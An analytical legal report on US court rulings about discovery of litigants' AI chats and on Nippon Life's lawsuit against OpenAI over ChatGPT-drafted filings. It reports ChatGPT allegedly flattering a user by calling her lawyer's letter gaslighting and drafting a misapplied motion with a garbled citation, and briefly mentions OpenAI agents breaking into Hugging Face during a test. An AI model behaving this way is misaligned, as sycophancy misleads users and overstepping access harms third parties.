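Sohyon Warner was pursuing an employment discrimination case against the company Gilbarco, at first with lawyers and then alone. Gilbarco asked the court to make her hand over everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Anthony Patti, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, refused the request on February 10, 2026, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*.

Patti's reasons were that Gilbarco had filed its request 18 days after discovery closed, that the material had little or no relevance, and that producing it would be out of proportion to its value. Patti also found that the material was Warner's work product, which a self-represented litigant has the right to protect.

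Gilbarco argued that Warner had given up this protection by using ChatGPT. Patti answered that a litigant loses the protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. He called ChatGPT and similar programs "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators somewhere in the background.

In the same order, Patti refused to make Gilbarco give Warner two internal investigation reports it had withheld. He wrote that each side wanted to see the other's thought processes while shielding its own, and he would not order either side to produce them.

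The ruling helps self-represented litigants but has limited force. The late filing was enough to defeat the request, so Patti's views on AI were an alternative ground. A magistrate judge's order also does not bind other courts. The parties had 14 days to object to the district judge, and AI Law Wiki's *News February 10 2026* (2026) noted no appeal as of mid-April.

### Bradley Heppner's Claude documents

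On the day of Patti's order, Jed Rakoff, a federal district judge in New York, reached the opposite result in a criminal case. He explained his reasons a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (2026).

Prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defense. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Heppner had lawyers, but they had not told him to use Claude.

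Rakoff found at least two, and perhaps all three, elements of attorney-client privilege missing:

- Claude is not a lawyer.
- The exchanges were not confidential. Under its privacy policy, Anthropic collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.
- Heppner was not using Claude to get legal advice. Rakoff thought this was a closer call, but noted that Claude says it cannot give formal legal advice.

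The last reason seems the weakest, because a person who asks for a defense strategy probably wants legal advice, even if the answer comes with a disclaimer. But the lack of a lawyer was enough to defeat the claim. Giving the documents to his lawyers later did not make them privileged either.

Heppner's lawyers also said the documents contained information they had given him. Rakoff replied in a footnote that even if this information had been privileged, Heppner had given up the privilege by sharing it with Claude. On that reasoning, someone who pastes a lawyer's letter into a chatbot could lose protection for the letter's advice as well as for the chat. Haynes Boone's *Texas Business Court* gives a similar warning about consumer chatbots. It adds that business versions whose contracts prohibit training and sharing might be treated differently, although no court had decided the point.

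Rakoff also rejected work-product protection. In his view, it exists to protect lawyers' thinking, but Heppner had written the documents on his own initiative, and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

### Archie Morgan and the name of his AI tool

In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, decided on March 30, 2026, Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, held that work-product protection can cover a self-represented litigant's use of AI. Archie Morgan, a former manager, was representing himself in a discrimination suit against V2X. The company wanted to know which AI tool he was using and to restrict how he used it.

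She started from the text of the federal civil rule, which protects material prepared by or for a "party" and does not require a lawyer. Courts had already applied it to the diaries and notes of people representing themselves. She reasoned that these litigants should get the same protections as everyone else because courts hold them to the same standards.

Braswell accepted that public chatbots collect data for training and other purposes, but did not think this removed all expectation of privacy. She pointed out that Google has access to millions of people's email, yet people who use Gmail do not give up all privacy. She also cited King and colleagues (2025), who noted that chatbots' conversational style encourages people to reveal more than they would to a search engine. An opponent is very unlikely to see a chat unless a court orders its release.

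Morgan still had to name any tool he had used with V2X's confidential information. He had not explained how the name would reveal his strategy. V2X also had good reason to ask, because he appeared to have put confidential information into an AI system.

### How far the rulings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the cases differ. Warner and Morgan had no lawyers, were in civil court and could rely on work product. Heppner had lawyers, faced criminal charges and also claimed attorney-client privilege. The provider's terms matter a great deal to attorney-client privilege, which requires confidentiality. They matter less to work product, because giving data to a company that reserves the right to share it with a regulator is still not giving it to the opponent. The law firm Jones Walker concludes that Patti and Rakoff both ruled correctly on the facts of their cases.

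Rakoff and Braswell also disagree about whose work the protection covers. Law professors Andrea Roth and Rebecca Wexler argue in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that Rakoff was wrong, because the federal rules protect material made by the parties themselves in both civil and criminal cases. Rakoff reasoned that the criminal rule limits what a defendant must hand over in pretrial discovery, whereas agents had seized Heppner's documents under a warrant. He also openly disagreed with an earlier New York decision that had protected material prepared without a lawyer's direction.

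The disagreement mainly affects people who have a lawyer but use a chatbot on their own. In June 2026, a Texas business court judge, Grant Dorfman, protected an executive's ChatGPT conversations under that state's rule, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery*. A Massachusetts judge, Debra Squires-Lee, reached the opposite result in a case where a plaintiff's girlfriend had used ChatGPT to draft a letter and other documents for him (New England Biz Law Update, 2026). Squires-Lee distinguished Morgan's case because this plaintiff had sophisticated lawyers, who had played no part in the decision to use ChatGPT.

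A person with a lawyer may therefore have less protection for their own chats than a person without one. Mondaq's *US courts find privilege applies to use of public AI tools* also notes this gap. If American courts heard their cases, the British users who checked up on their lawyers with a chatbot would have the weaker protection.

### Subpoenas and partial access

Most of the American rulings on self-represented people in civil cases have reached the same conclusion. In April, a federal court in New Mexico adopted Braswell's reasoning in *Tym v. Cerno*. In June, Rhonda Fischer, a New York state trial judge, applied the same reasoning in *Assini v Hayward* (2026). The plaintiffs had subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and answers that John Recchio, a self-represented defendant, had used in the case. Fischer canceled the subpoena, but she warned Recchio that his use of AI "frustrates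 the litigation" and that breaking the court's rules on it could lead to sanctions.

Under New York law, the protection covers material prepared *solely* in anticipation of litigation, and an opponent can overcome it by showing substantial need and that they can't get the equivalent without undue hardship. If a tenant asks a chatbot how to treat damp in March, complains to it about the landlord in June and drafts a lawsuit with it in August, the August messages have the best claim to protection, even if all three conversations are in one chat.

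On October 21, 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Florida refused Shmuley Boteach's request to protect all his communications with AI. The Fontainebleau hotel in Miami Beach was suing Boteach, a rabbi and media personality, for defamation. The judge held that using AI does not automatically protect communications or require their disclosure, according to Crowell's (2026) tracker of such rulings. Boteach could still claim protection for particular documents if he had evidence that he had prepared them for litigation. According to Law360's *Fontainebleau Wins Access To Some Of Rabbi's AI Chats*, the judge let the hotel obtain some chats about it and its staff because they might show whether Boteach meant to harm the hotel, which could affect punitive damages.

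Deciding document by document is fairer than protecting or exposing everything, but it means a lot of work for someone without a lawyer. A litigant with months of chats would have to sort them, explain when the dispute began and support each claim with evidence.

None of these American decisions comes from an appeals court, so another trial judge could rule differently. Criminal defendants have particular reason to be careful. Roth and Wexler report that in June 2026 federal prosecutors in New York were defending a warrant that sought another defendant's ChatGPT prompts directly from OpenAI.

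### Uploading the opponent's confidential documents

A litigant can obtain the other side's personnel files, medical records or trade secrets through discovery. Courts often issue protective orders that limit what the parties may do with such material. A litigant who uploads it to a chatbot may violate the order, even if the chat would otherwise count as work product.

In Morgan's case, Braswell barred both sides from putting confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract does the following:

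- It prohibits the provider from storing or using the information to train or improve its model.
- It prohibits disclosure to anyone else, unless the service cannot work without it and the recipient accepts equally strict obligations.
- It lets the user have the information deleted on request.

The user must also keep written proof of these terms. A promise not to train on the data would not be enough by itself. The ban covers information as well as files, so typing in a coworker's salary from a confidential spreadsheet would also violate it.

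Braswell acknowledged that this rules out most, if not all, free and cheap AI tools for confidential material and puts self-represented litigants at a disadvantage. Business accounts that qualify may be too expensive for one person or available only to organizations. Morgan could still use a chatbot to research discrimination law or organize his own recollections, but not to compare confidential personnel records, which might be the most time-consuming part of his case. Braswell therefore strongly cautioned the parties against marking too many documents confidential, which would needlessly prevent Morgan from using a chatbot to review them.

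A federal court in Kansas went further in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, decided five days earlier and also listed by Charlotin. It barred the parties from putting any discovery material, confidential or not, into open AI tools, though it allowed secure, closed ones. The court worried that nobody could retrieve or delete data once a tool had trained on it. This rule is easier to follow than Braswell's because the parties don't have to check documents for a label, but it keeps even harmless documents out of ordinary chatbots.

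Courts may also ask about past uploads. Jones Walker reports that the judge in the Texas case ordered the executive's side to identify every discovery document it had shared with ChatGPT and to produce pages that were not genuine work product. Warner avoided such an inquiry partly because Gilbarco had no evidence that she had uploaded confidential documents.

Britain's Upper Tribunal took a stricter view of open tools in November 2025, saying that putting client letters into ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain" and waives legal privilege. The tribunal was addressing lawyers, who owe their clients confidentiality, and it overstated the exposure, because sending text to a provider does not publish it. A self-represented person in Britain still has reason to take the risk seriously, especially before pasting in a solicitor's advice.

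### The case for and against protection

Kim reports that judges are asking which of a lawyer's rights and duties should apply now that chatbots do some of a lawyer's work. One of these judges, Judge Garfinkel, has suggested that people's conversations with chatbots about their cases may deserve protection.

The best argument for protecting these chats is that preparing a case requires candor. A lawyer can write a private memo on the weaknesses of a client's claim. If opponents can obtain the chats that serve the same purpose for self-represented litigants, those litigants are safest never asking a chatbot about weaknesses, and the answers they get will be even more one-sided. Vyas (2026), in *Confidentiality of AI Conversations*, would give self-represented people the stronger protection that lawyers' opinions receive, and would extend it to the chatbot's replies. If that protection failed,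 judges could still keep the conversations out of evidence under the rule that lets them exclude unfairly prejudicial material.

Roth and Wexler think attorney-client privilege could also protect some chats under existing law. Courts have long extended the privilege to outsiders whose help is necessary for a lawyer to advise a client, such as an interpreter, even when the client chose the interpreter. A chatbot that helps someone organize the facts for a lawyer might qualify. This would help a person preparing for an appointment at a legal clinic, but not someone who never consults a lawyer.

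The law professor Ira Robbins, whom Rakoff quotes, makes the main objection in principle. He argues that privileges depend on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. A chatbot meets none of these conditions. This is a strong argument against treating a chatbot as a lawyer, but a weaker one against work-product protection, which already covers a litigant's private notes.

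Protecting chats from disclosure can also hide the truth. Suppose a plaintiff tells a chatbot that his back hurt long before the accident, then denies it under oath. The chat may be the only proof that he is lying. Roth and Wexler accept that some exchanges should remain available, citing a suspect in recent Florida shootings who asked ChatGPT how to conceal the crime.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a broader "AI privilege" that would treat talking to an AI like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Depending on how lawmakers wrote it, that privilege could shield conversations unrelated to any legal case. Work-product protection suits self-represented litigants better because it covers only preparation for a lawsuit and, at least in its ordinary form, does not apply when the opponent has a substantial need for the material. In the back-injury example, a judge could read the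 chat privately and decide whether the defendant needs it.

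## A settled claim reopened with ChatGPT: Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America settled a disability claim with Graciela Dela Torre in 2024. In March 2026 it sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, accusing it of helping her try to undo the settlement. Nippon is asking for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Dela Torre is not a party to the lawsuit, but her conversations with ChatGPT are central to it. Most public information about the dispute comes from Nippon's complaint, which gives only one side's account.

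### The settlement and the lawyer's letter

Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer, Nippon Express USA. According to the complaint by Nippon Life (2026), she claimed long-term benefits in July 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. The insurer approved the claim, then stopped paying in November 2021 after deciding that she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. She sued in December 2022.

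The two sides settled on January 2, 2024. Dela Torre accepted a payment and signed a release giving up every claim connected with the policy. Later that month the court dismissed her case "with prejudice", which meant she could not bring the same claim again.

A year later, on January 3, 2025, she wrote to one of her lawyers, Kevin Probst, that errors or missing documents might have affected the settlement and that she wanted to challenge it or reopen the case. Probst replied on January 7 that she had signed a release and could not reopen the case.

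Nippon alleges that she then uploaded Probst's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted", or manipulated into doubting her own judgment. ChatGPT allegedly answered that the letter was gaslighting because it invalidated her feelings, dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility. In Nippon's account, the answer did not address whether Probst was right about the release.

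She fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement. ChatGPT allegedly drafted a motion under Rule 60(b), which lets a federal court reopen a case for a few specific reasons. The motion argued that her former lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and that she had learned some of the terms only later. She entered her appearance as a self-represented party on January 22, two days before the rule's one-year limit for those arguments ran out.

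Rule 60(b) does let a party ask a court to reopen a case, so Probst's answer was a little too absolute if he meant that nobody could even ask. But for the blank page, the motion cited the part of the rule that covers misconduct by an *opposing* party, and Dela Torre was accusing her own lawyers. If Nippon describes the motion correctly, it is an example of misused authority.

### The court's ruling and the later filings

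The court denied the motion on February 13, 2025, and held that the settlement was valid and enforceable. According to Nippon, the court wrote in its order that Dela Torre's "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

The day before, she had sued two other companies, Davies Life & Health and Allsup. On March 10 she added Nippon to that case, allegedly repeating claims she had already released. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) describes Nippon as having successfully defended both suits, but Nippon's complaint, filed three weeks before that article, does not report that the second suit had ended.

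Accounts of the number of filings vary. Bayles (2026), in *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, counts about four dozen in the attempt to reopen the first case. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, gives more than 60 and a subpoena across both. Nippon's own lists are longer:

- After the motion to reopen, she filed 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and one subpoena in the first case.
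- In the second case, she filed 44 motions, demands and similar papers, and 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a court to accept a fact without proof. One filing appears in both groups, so the total is 57.

That makes 87 filings, or 88 with the motion to reopen. Nippon puts its costs at about $300,000, or roughly $3,400 per filing.

Nippon alleges that ChatGPT drafted or helped draft all of them. Its evidence includes their tone, their layout, and scales-of-justice icons like those in ChatGPT's answers. Dela Torre has called ChatGPT a tool "specifically designed to help individuals like me", which suggests she used it but not that it wrote every page.

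One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway* as a 2013 federal decision from South Carolina about arbitration in an employee-benefits dispute. Nippon found no such decision at that citation and said the case was made up. Bayles found a real case of that name, in which the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the computer company Gateway could not force a consumer dispute into arbitration. The filing apparently used a real case's name with the wrong court, year and subject.

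The court reportedly upheld the settlement and rejected Dela Torre's reasons for reopening the case. These findings are much narrower than Nippon's accusations. Nippon claims that her later motions served "no legitimate legal or procedural purpose," but some commentary wrongly attributes that claim to the courts.

### What Nippon has to prove

For its first claim, interference with a contract, Nippon must prove five things under Illinois law:

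- It had a valid contract with Dela Torre.
- OpenAI knew about the contract.
- OpenAI intentionally and unjustifiably induced her to break it.
- She broke it because of OpenAI's wrongful conduct.
- Nippon suffered a loss.

The court has already upheld the settlement, so the hardest things for Nippon to prove are knowledge and intent. Nippon argues that OpenAI knew about the settlement because Dela Torre described it to ChatGPT. It also alleges that OpenAI programs ChatGPT to keep users engaged, and that ChatGPT helped her break the settlement for that reason. But a company does not normally know everything its customers type, and OpenAI could want users to keep chatting without wanting any of them to break a contract.

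It is also debatable whether the motion to reopen broke the contract. In it, Dela Torre asked a judge to decide whether the settlement should stand. Treating that request as a breach would penalize people who really did sign under pressure. Nippon has a better argument about the second lawsuit, because Dela Torre added Nippon to it after the court had upheld the settlement.

The second claim is abuse of process, which means using a court procedure for a purpose it was not designed for. Nippon must show that Dela Torre had an ulterior motive and used the court's procedures improperly, and that OpenAI knowingly helped her. Nippon cites four decisions to support holding helpers liable, but none comes from an Illinois court.

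Nippon's examples of improper acts are fairly strong. Dela Torre allegedly issued a subpoena for surveillance records in a case that had been over for a year, and gave Nippon five days to comply. After the court gave Nippon's injured lawyer more time to respond, she asked it to make him prove his condition. Her motive is less clear. Nippon alleges that she wanted revenge, but an angry person may also sincerely want her benefits back. It is also not obvious that OpenAI knew why she was filing.

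The third claim is unauthorized practice of law, so Nippon has to show that OpenAI practiced law in Illinois without a license. Illinois courts define the practice of law broadly enough to include preparing court papers and advising clients. Nippon relies on a statute from the 1800s that applies to any unlicensed "person". Kalish points out that Illinois also has a 1917 statute aimed at corporations, which seems a better fit, but Nippon did not use it.

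### Would she have filed anyway?

Nippon's own timeline weakens its argument that ChatGPT caused the attempt to reopen the case. Dela Torre told Probst on January 3 that she wanted to reopen it, and she allegedly began using ChatGPT for legal help four days later. Without ChatGPT, she might have found another lawyer or written a motion by hand, as Donald Sauve did with his first complaint.

Dela Torre wanted to reopen the case, but Probst's refusal could have ended the matter. If ChatGPT had explained why the release was probably binding, she might have accepted his advice or asked another lawyer. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues make it plausible that an affirming answer made her more certain, but Sun and colleagues found little effect on people who were already sure. We can't tell from either study whether she was already sure.

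Nippon's argument about the number of filings is more convincing. Nippon alleges that a layperson with no legal experience and "purportedly" injured hands could not have filed so much so often without ChatGPT. The point about her hands is awkward for an insurer that stopped her benefits because it decided she was no longer disabled. But even a healthy person would struggle to write 88 legal documents alone in about a year. The number of filings matters most for abuse of process, where the repeated filings are the alleged wrong. For interference with the contract, a single motion or lawsuit could be the breach, and further filings would mainly affect the size of the loss.

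Dela Torre's final decision to file does not by itself defeat the interference claim. The law can hold someone liable for persuading another person to break a contract, even though that person chose to break it. Nippon has to show that ChatGPT's answers changed Dela Torre's decision and that OpenAI is legally responsible for the change.

The full chats would be the best evidence, because they might show whether ChatGPT warned her about the release, whether she ignored the warning, and who first suggested suing again. Bayles could not determine whether Nippon had obtained the chats. In a September 2025 filing, Dela Torre complained that Nippon was "demanding access to my private login credentials". She may be able to claim work-product protection for the chats she used to prepare her motions. Her question about Probst's letter could be harder to protect, because she still had lawyers when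 she asked it.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes its main arguments:

- ChatGPT is a program without "any degree of legal knowledge or skill", so it cannot practice law.
- Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool.
- The judge in her cases was responsible for deciding whether her arguments were appropriate.
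- Users agree not to rely on ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice.
- Nippon's frustration at having to defend itself against a self-represented person is no reason to hold OpenAI liable.

OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT predicts a suitable sequence of words and therefore cannot have the knowledge and intent that the other two claims require. It argued that Nippon should direct its complaint at individuals who misuse the program, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). A company spokesperson told Bayles that the lawsuit "lacks any merit whatsoever".

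Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for claiming that ChatGPT uses no legal knowledge while also calling it a helpful tool that "advances access to justice". The two positions can be consistent, since a law book has no knowledge but still helps people. But ChatGPT, unlike a law book, can read a lawyer's letter and give an opinion on it. It is also hard to accept that ChatGPT uses no legal knowledge when it can draft a motion under the right federal rule, even if it misapplies the rule.

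Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT. It argued that OpenAI showed its intent through the way it trained the model, and knew about the chats because it monitors them. This argument avoids the question of whether software can intend anything. But automated monitoring does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's settlement, and training a model for millions of people is weak evidence of a plan to break one contract.

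Mealey's *Insurer Wants More Briefing After It Says Posthack Comments Show ChatGPT Intent* (2026) reports that Nippon asked in August to file another brief. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July, and OpenAI afterward described them as "hyperfocused" on a goal and willing to go to extreme lengths. Nippon argues that this contradicts OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a mere tool. The statements make it harder to say that no AI system pursues goals, but how agents behaved while trying to beat a test in 2026 reveals little about what a chatbot was doing when it read a letter in January 2025.

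The case was still pending when Kalish wrote in October 2026, and the judge did not appear to have ruled on the motion to dismiss by early December. At this stage the judge has to assume that Nippon's account is true, so letting the case continue would not establish that it is. A dismissal would not necessarily mean that ChatGPT gave good advice.

### The argument that ChatGPT was a defective product

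In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026), Eran Kahana, a lawyer who specializes in AI, argues that Nippon should treat OpenAI as a manufacturer that released a product with an unsafe design. A product has a design defect if it creates a foreseeable risk that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced. Kahana considers it foreseeable that people would take legal disputes to a chatbot whose maker had advertised its success on the bar exam. The alternative he proposes is a chatbot that refuses to give conclusions about a particular person's case and points out what it doesn't know, such as local court rules.

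This theory does not require a court to decide whether software can practice law or intend a breach. It also focuses on the design choices OpenAI made for all its users rather than on a single conversation. Disclaimers would be a weaker defense, because a manufacturer generally cannot avoid liability for a dangerous design by telling customers not to rely on the product. For the same reason, Kahana thinks OpenAI's later ban on using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice does not fix the design.

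Kahana's later essay *Designed to Agree*, published by Stanford Law School, identifies sycophancy as a defect that can move a conversation from explaining the law to writing a court filing. A plaintiff could test for it by giving the model the same letter twice, once with a neutral request to assess it and once with a hint that the user hopes the lawyer is wrong. If the model concluded that the lawyer was gaslighting the user only when given the hint, that would be good evidence that the user's hopes were shaping its answer. The test would have to use the same version of ChatGPT that Dela Torre used, since a newer one might behave differently.

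Kahana acknowledges that no court had applied product-liability law to a generative AI system in this way. American courts also generally do not allow product-liability claims for purely financial losses, and Nippon's main loss is legal fees. Nippon invoked product liability in its reply to OpenAI, but its complaint contains no such claim, so Nippon would probably have to amend it.

The proposed alternative, in which ChatGPT would refuse to discuss anyone's own case, would also deny help to a tenant with a valid defense. Kahana accepts in the later essay that refusing at the first personal answer would be too early, because many people who cannot afford a lawyer have no other help readily available.

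### An accurate answer and an agreeable wrong one

The legal theories distinguish between two hypothetical answers from ChatGPT to Dela Torre: "Your release is probably binding, and a motion to reopen would probably fail," and "Your lawyer manipulated you, and the settlement is void."

| Theory | Accurate answer | Agreeable wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | Probably no liability, because the answer discourages a breach | Possible liability if OpenAI knew about the contract and intended the breach |
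| Abuse of process | Probably no liability | Possible liability if she had an improper purpose and OpenAI knowingly helped; a mistake alone is not enough |
| Unauthorized practice of law | Possible liability, because this is still personal legal advice | Possible liability for the same reason |
| Defective product | Probably no liability, because the answer caused no harm | Possible liability if a reasonable safer design would have prevented the harm |

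The unauthorized-practice claim is therefore a poor way to discourage sycophancy. On that claim alone, OpenAI could be liable even if ChatGPT had told Dela Torre that her lawyer was right. Nippon also wants an order permanently barring OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois. As Kahana notes, OpenAI could obey only by redesigning ChatGPT, and the judge would have to specify which answers ChatGPT must refuse to give. A broad order could block good answers as well as bad ones.

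Product liability comes closest to addressing agreeable wrong answers, but it does not cover every problem. Dela Torre might have received an accurate answer and still asked for a motion. A lawyer can refuse to sign a hopeless filing and risks sanctions for signing one, but a chatbot could clearly warn her and still write the motion. That might be acceptable, since she has a right to ask the court, but Nippon would still have had to pay to respond.

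### What a misled user could do

If Nippon wins, none of the money will go to Dela Torre. Nippon has also asked the court to stop OpenAI from giving her any more legal help. She does not appear to see herself as OpenAI's victim, and has objected in court to Nippon's attack on a tool she finds useful.

Another user who wanted to sue OpenAI for malpractice would have a difficult claim. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) takes its test for a lawyer-client relationship from a Minnesota case, *Togstad*. A relationship exists when someone seeks and receives legal advice from an attorney in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. Pierga thinks a human who did what ChatGPT allegedly did would probably have been practicing law without a license. But the test refers to an attorney, and OpenAI can point to its warnings against relying on ChatGPT.

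Consumer law may offer more. Bayles describes *Janson v. LegalZoom*, in which a federal court in Missouri let customers pursue a claim that LegalZoom, an online document service, had practiced law without a license. The judge wrote that using a computer program instead of pen and paper did not change "the essence of the transaction". But LegalZoom's customers had bought documents that its employees reviewed. Someone who used a free chatbot has no fee to recover and would need to prove a different loss.

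Regulators could also act. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy on AI systems that secretly steer their answers toward goals the user did not ask for. Kahana suggests, as his own inference, that the policy could cover a chatbot whose developer rewards it for keeping people engaged. The agency would still have to prove that the company misled consumers about something important to them. Individuals cannot sue under the federal law that the policy interprets.

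A user could also bring a product-liability claim. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a man who alleges that inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Product-liability law fits his physical injury better than it fits a lost lawsuit. Legislators could create a more direct remedy. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that when Nippon sued, New York legislators were advancing a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue.

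Even if the user had a right to sue, they would have to show that the bad advice harmed them. Dela Torre could point to any filing fees and the time she spent, but the court's ruling suggests that she had no valuable claim left to lose. Someone who refused a $6,000 settlement because a chatbot exaggerated their chances, and then lost at trial, would have a clearer loss. They would still need to prove that they would have accepted the offer if they had received an honest answer.

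## Who may give legal advice, and how the rules treat software

Whether ChatGPT practiced law when it answered Graciela Dela Torre depends partly on where she lives. As Pierga explains, every American jurisdiction restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers to protect the public from incompetent advice. Anyone else who gives legal advice or provides other reserved services commits the unauthorized practice of law. The restriction applies to whoever provides the help. The user does nothing wrong, because people may act for themselves. States define legal practice differently, and in England anyone may give most kinds of legal advice. Courts and legislators wrote nearly all of these rules with human advisers in mind.

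### One question, three answers

Suppose a woman settled a dispute with her insurer, signed a release, and saw the court dismiss her case 11 months ago. She now regrets it and asks a chatbot, "Can I reopen my settlement?" The chatbot could respond in three ways:

- **A general answer:** "A federal court can reopen a closed case for a few reasons, such as fraud by the other side. For that reason, you have to ask within a year."
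- **An answer applied to her facts:** "You understood the release and changed your mind later, so a court would probably refuse."
- **A drafted motion:** a document asking the judge to reopen the case, with her name and case number on it, ready to sign and file.

Legal information explains the law in general terms, while legal advice applies it to a particular person's situation. Many states also treat preparing a court paper for someone else as practicing law, even if that person signs and files it.

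Courts made a similar distinction long before chatbots. In 1967, New York's highest court allowed Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, to publish *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions for passing on property. The book addressed the public, whereas a lawyer advises a particular person. A chatbot fits neither description well, because millions of people use the same program but it writes each answer for one person, about the facts that person typed in.

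The line is also easy to get around. The chatbot could say, "When people sign a release and later regret it, courts usually refuse to reopen the case." That is a general statement, but the woman can easily apply it to herself. But the most useful thing a chatbot could tell her may be that she has about a month left to file. A strict regulator might call that advice because it applies a rule to her case, even though it takes only simple arithmetic.

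Eran Kahana, in his second essay for Stanford Law School, divides the path from information to a court filing into four stages:

1. The system tailors an explanation to the facts the user gave.
2. It says how the law applies to the user's case.
3. It changes its assessment because of the conclusion the user wants.
4. It recommends an action or writes a legal document.

Kahana draws the legal line at the second stage, though his first two stages are hard to distinguish. He treats a tailored explanation as harmless information at stage one, but also warns that refusing to answer at stage two would block a "harmless personalized explanation".

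The third stage is sycophancy, which is not part of the legal definition. If a chatbot recites only the general rules on fraud and pressure because the woman seems to hope they apply, it has given her nothing but information. That information may still mislead her far more than an honest prediction that she would lose.

### Illinois, Texas, Utah and England

The table shows roughly how four places would treat the three answers if they came from a company with no license to practice law.

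| Place | General answer | Answer applied to her facts | Drafted motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Allowed | Unauthorized practice | Unauthorized practice |
| Texas | Allowed | Probably exempt, if the software carries a clear notice | Probably exempt, on the same condition |
| Utah | Allowed | Needs permission under a state experiment | Needs permission under a state experiment |
| England and Wales | Allowed | Allowed | Drafting is probably allowed, but running the case for her is not |

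Illinois defines the practice of law broadly. In a 1931 case about a bank, the state's Supreme Court said it covers advising clients and acting for them "in matters connected with the law", as well as preparing court papers. The court has since confirmed that it includes services outside the courtroom that require legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT has no legal knowledge or skill seems aimed at that test. The word "clients" may give the company another argument, because someone using a free chatbot is not obviously anyone's client.

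In 1999, a federal judge banned the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer in Texas. The program, much simpler than a chatbot, asked users questions and filled in legal forms. Within months, the legislature made an exception for software. Section 81.101 of the Texas Government Code now excludes books, forms, computer software and similar products from the practice of law if they "clearly and conspicuously" state that they are no substitute for an attorney's advice. After the change, an appeals court lifted the ban.

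The legislators were thinking of packaged forms, and no court seems to have decided whether the exception covers a chatbot that discusses a user's case for hours. If it does, Texas requires only a clear notice, so a chatbot could tell the woman that her lawyer had tricked her, draft a hopeless motion, and still fall within the exception.

In August 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a "regulatory sandbox" to test new legal services. Approved providers may offer help that would otherwise be unauthorized practice of law, including through software with no lawyer involved. They must report data on their services, and the regulator can suspend them. One participant, Rasa Legal, uses software to tell people whether they can clear a criminal record. The court planned to run the experiment until August 2027.

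The Utah court told its regulators to look for three harms to consumers: getting a wrong or unsuitable legal result, failing to exercise a right because of ignorance or bad advice, and buying a service they did not need. Sycophantic advice could easily cause either of the first two, so Utah's rules target the problem more directly than a ban on all personal advice does. But the regulators rely partly on complaints, and a user who never learns that the advice was wrong has no reason to complain. The sandbox also suits a narrow service like Rasa's better than ChatGPT, which answers questions on every kind of law for people in every state.

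In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only six activities for authorized people, including speaking for someone else in court, conducting litigation, and preparing certain property and probate documents. General legal advice is not on the list, so a chatbot can tell an English tenant that she has a good defense without breaking the Act. But an unregulated adviser does not need insurance, and the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers, cannot help her.

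A company that wants to do more can apply to become a law firm. In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had authorized Garfield.Law, the first firm in England and Wales to provide its services through AI. Garfield helps people and businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from a polite reminder through to a small claims trial if necessary. The client must approve each step. The software does not suggest case law, which the regulator considers too risky, and named solicitors are responsible for what it produces.

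These conditions deal well with invented cases and with who pays for a mistake. They are less effective when a client leaves out a relevant fact, such as that the goods arrived broken. Garfield's clients are the people owed money. Someone who receives one of its letters and cannot afford a lawyer may well ask an ordinary chatbot to help with the reply.

### New York's bill on chatbots that pose as professionals

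The original version of New York Senate Bill 7263, which Kristen Gonzalez introduced in April 2025, would have barred a chatbot's owner from letting it give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that an unlicensed person could not lawfully give. That version, which LegiPlex reproduces, would also have let people sue for the damage they suffered.

The sponsor, Gonzalez (2026), described a narrower aim in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*. She argued that a person who poses as a doctor and makes someone sick commits a crime, and that the same standard should apply to a chatbot that makes up a license. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accepted that concern but objected that the bill went far beyond impersonation and left courts to guess where lawful information ends. The objection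 is convincing, because a company facing lawsuits over that limit would probably have blocked a good deal of lawful information to be safe.

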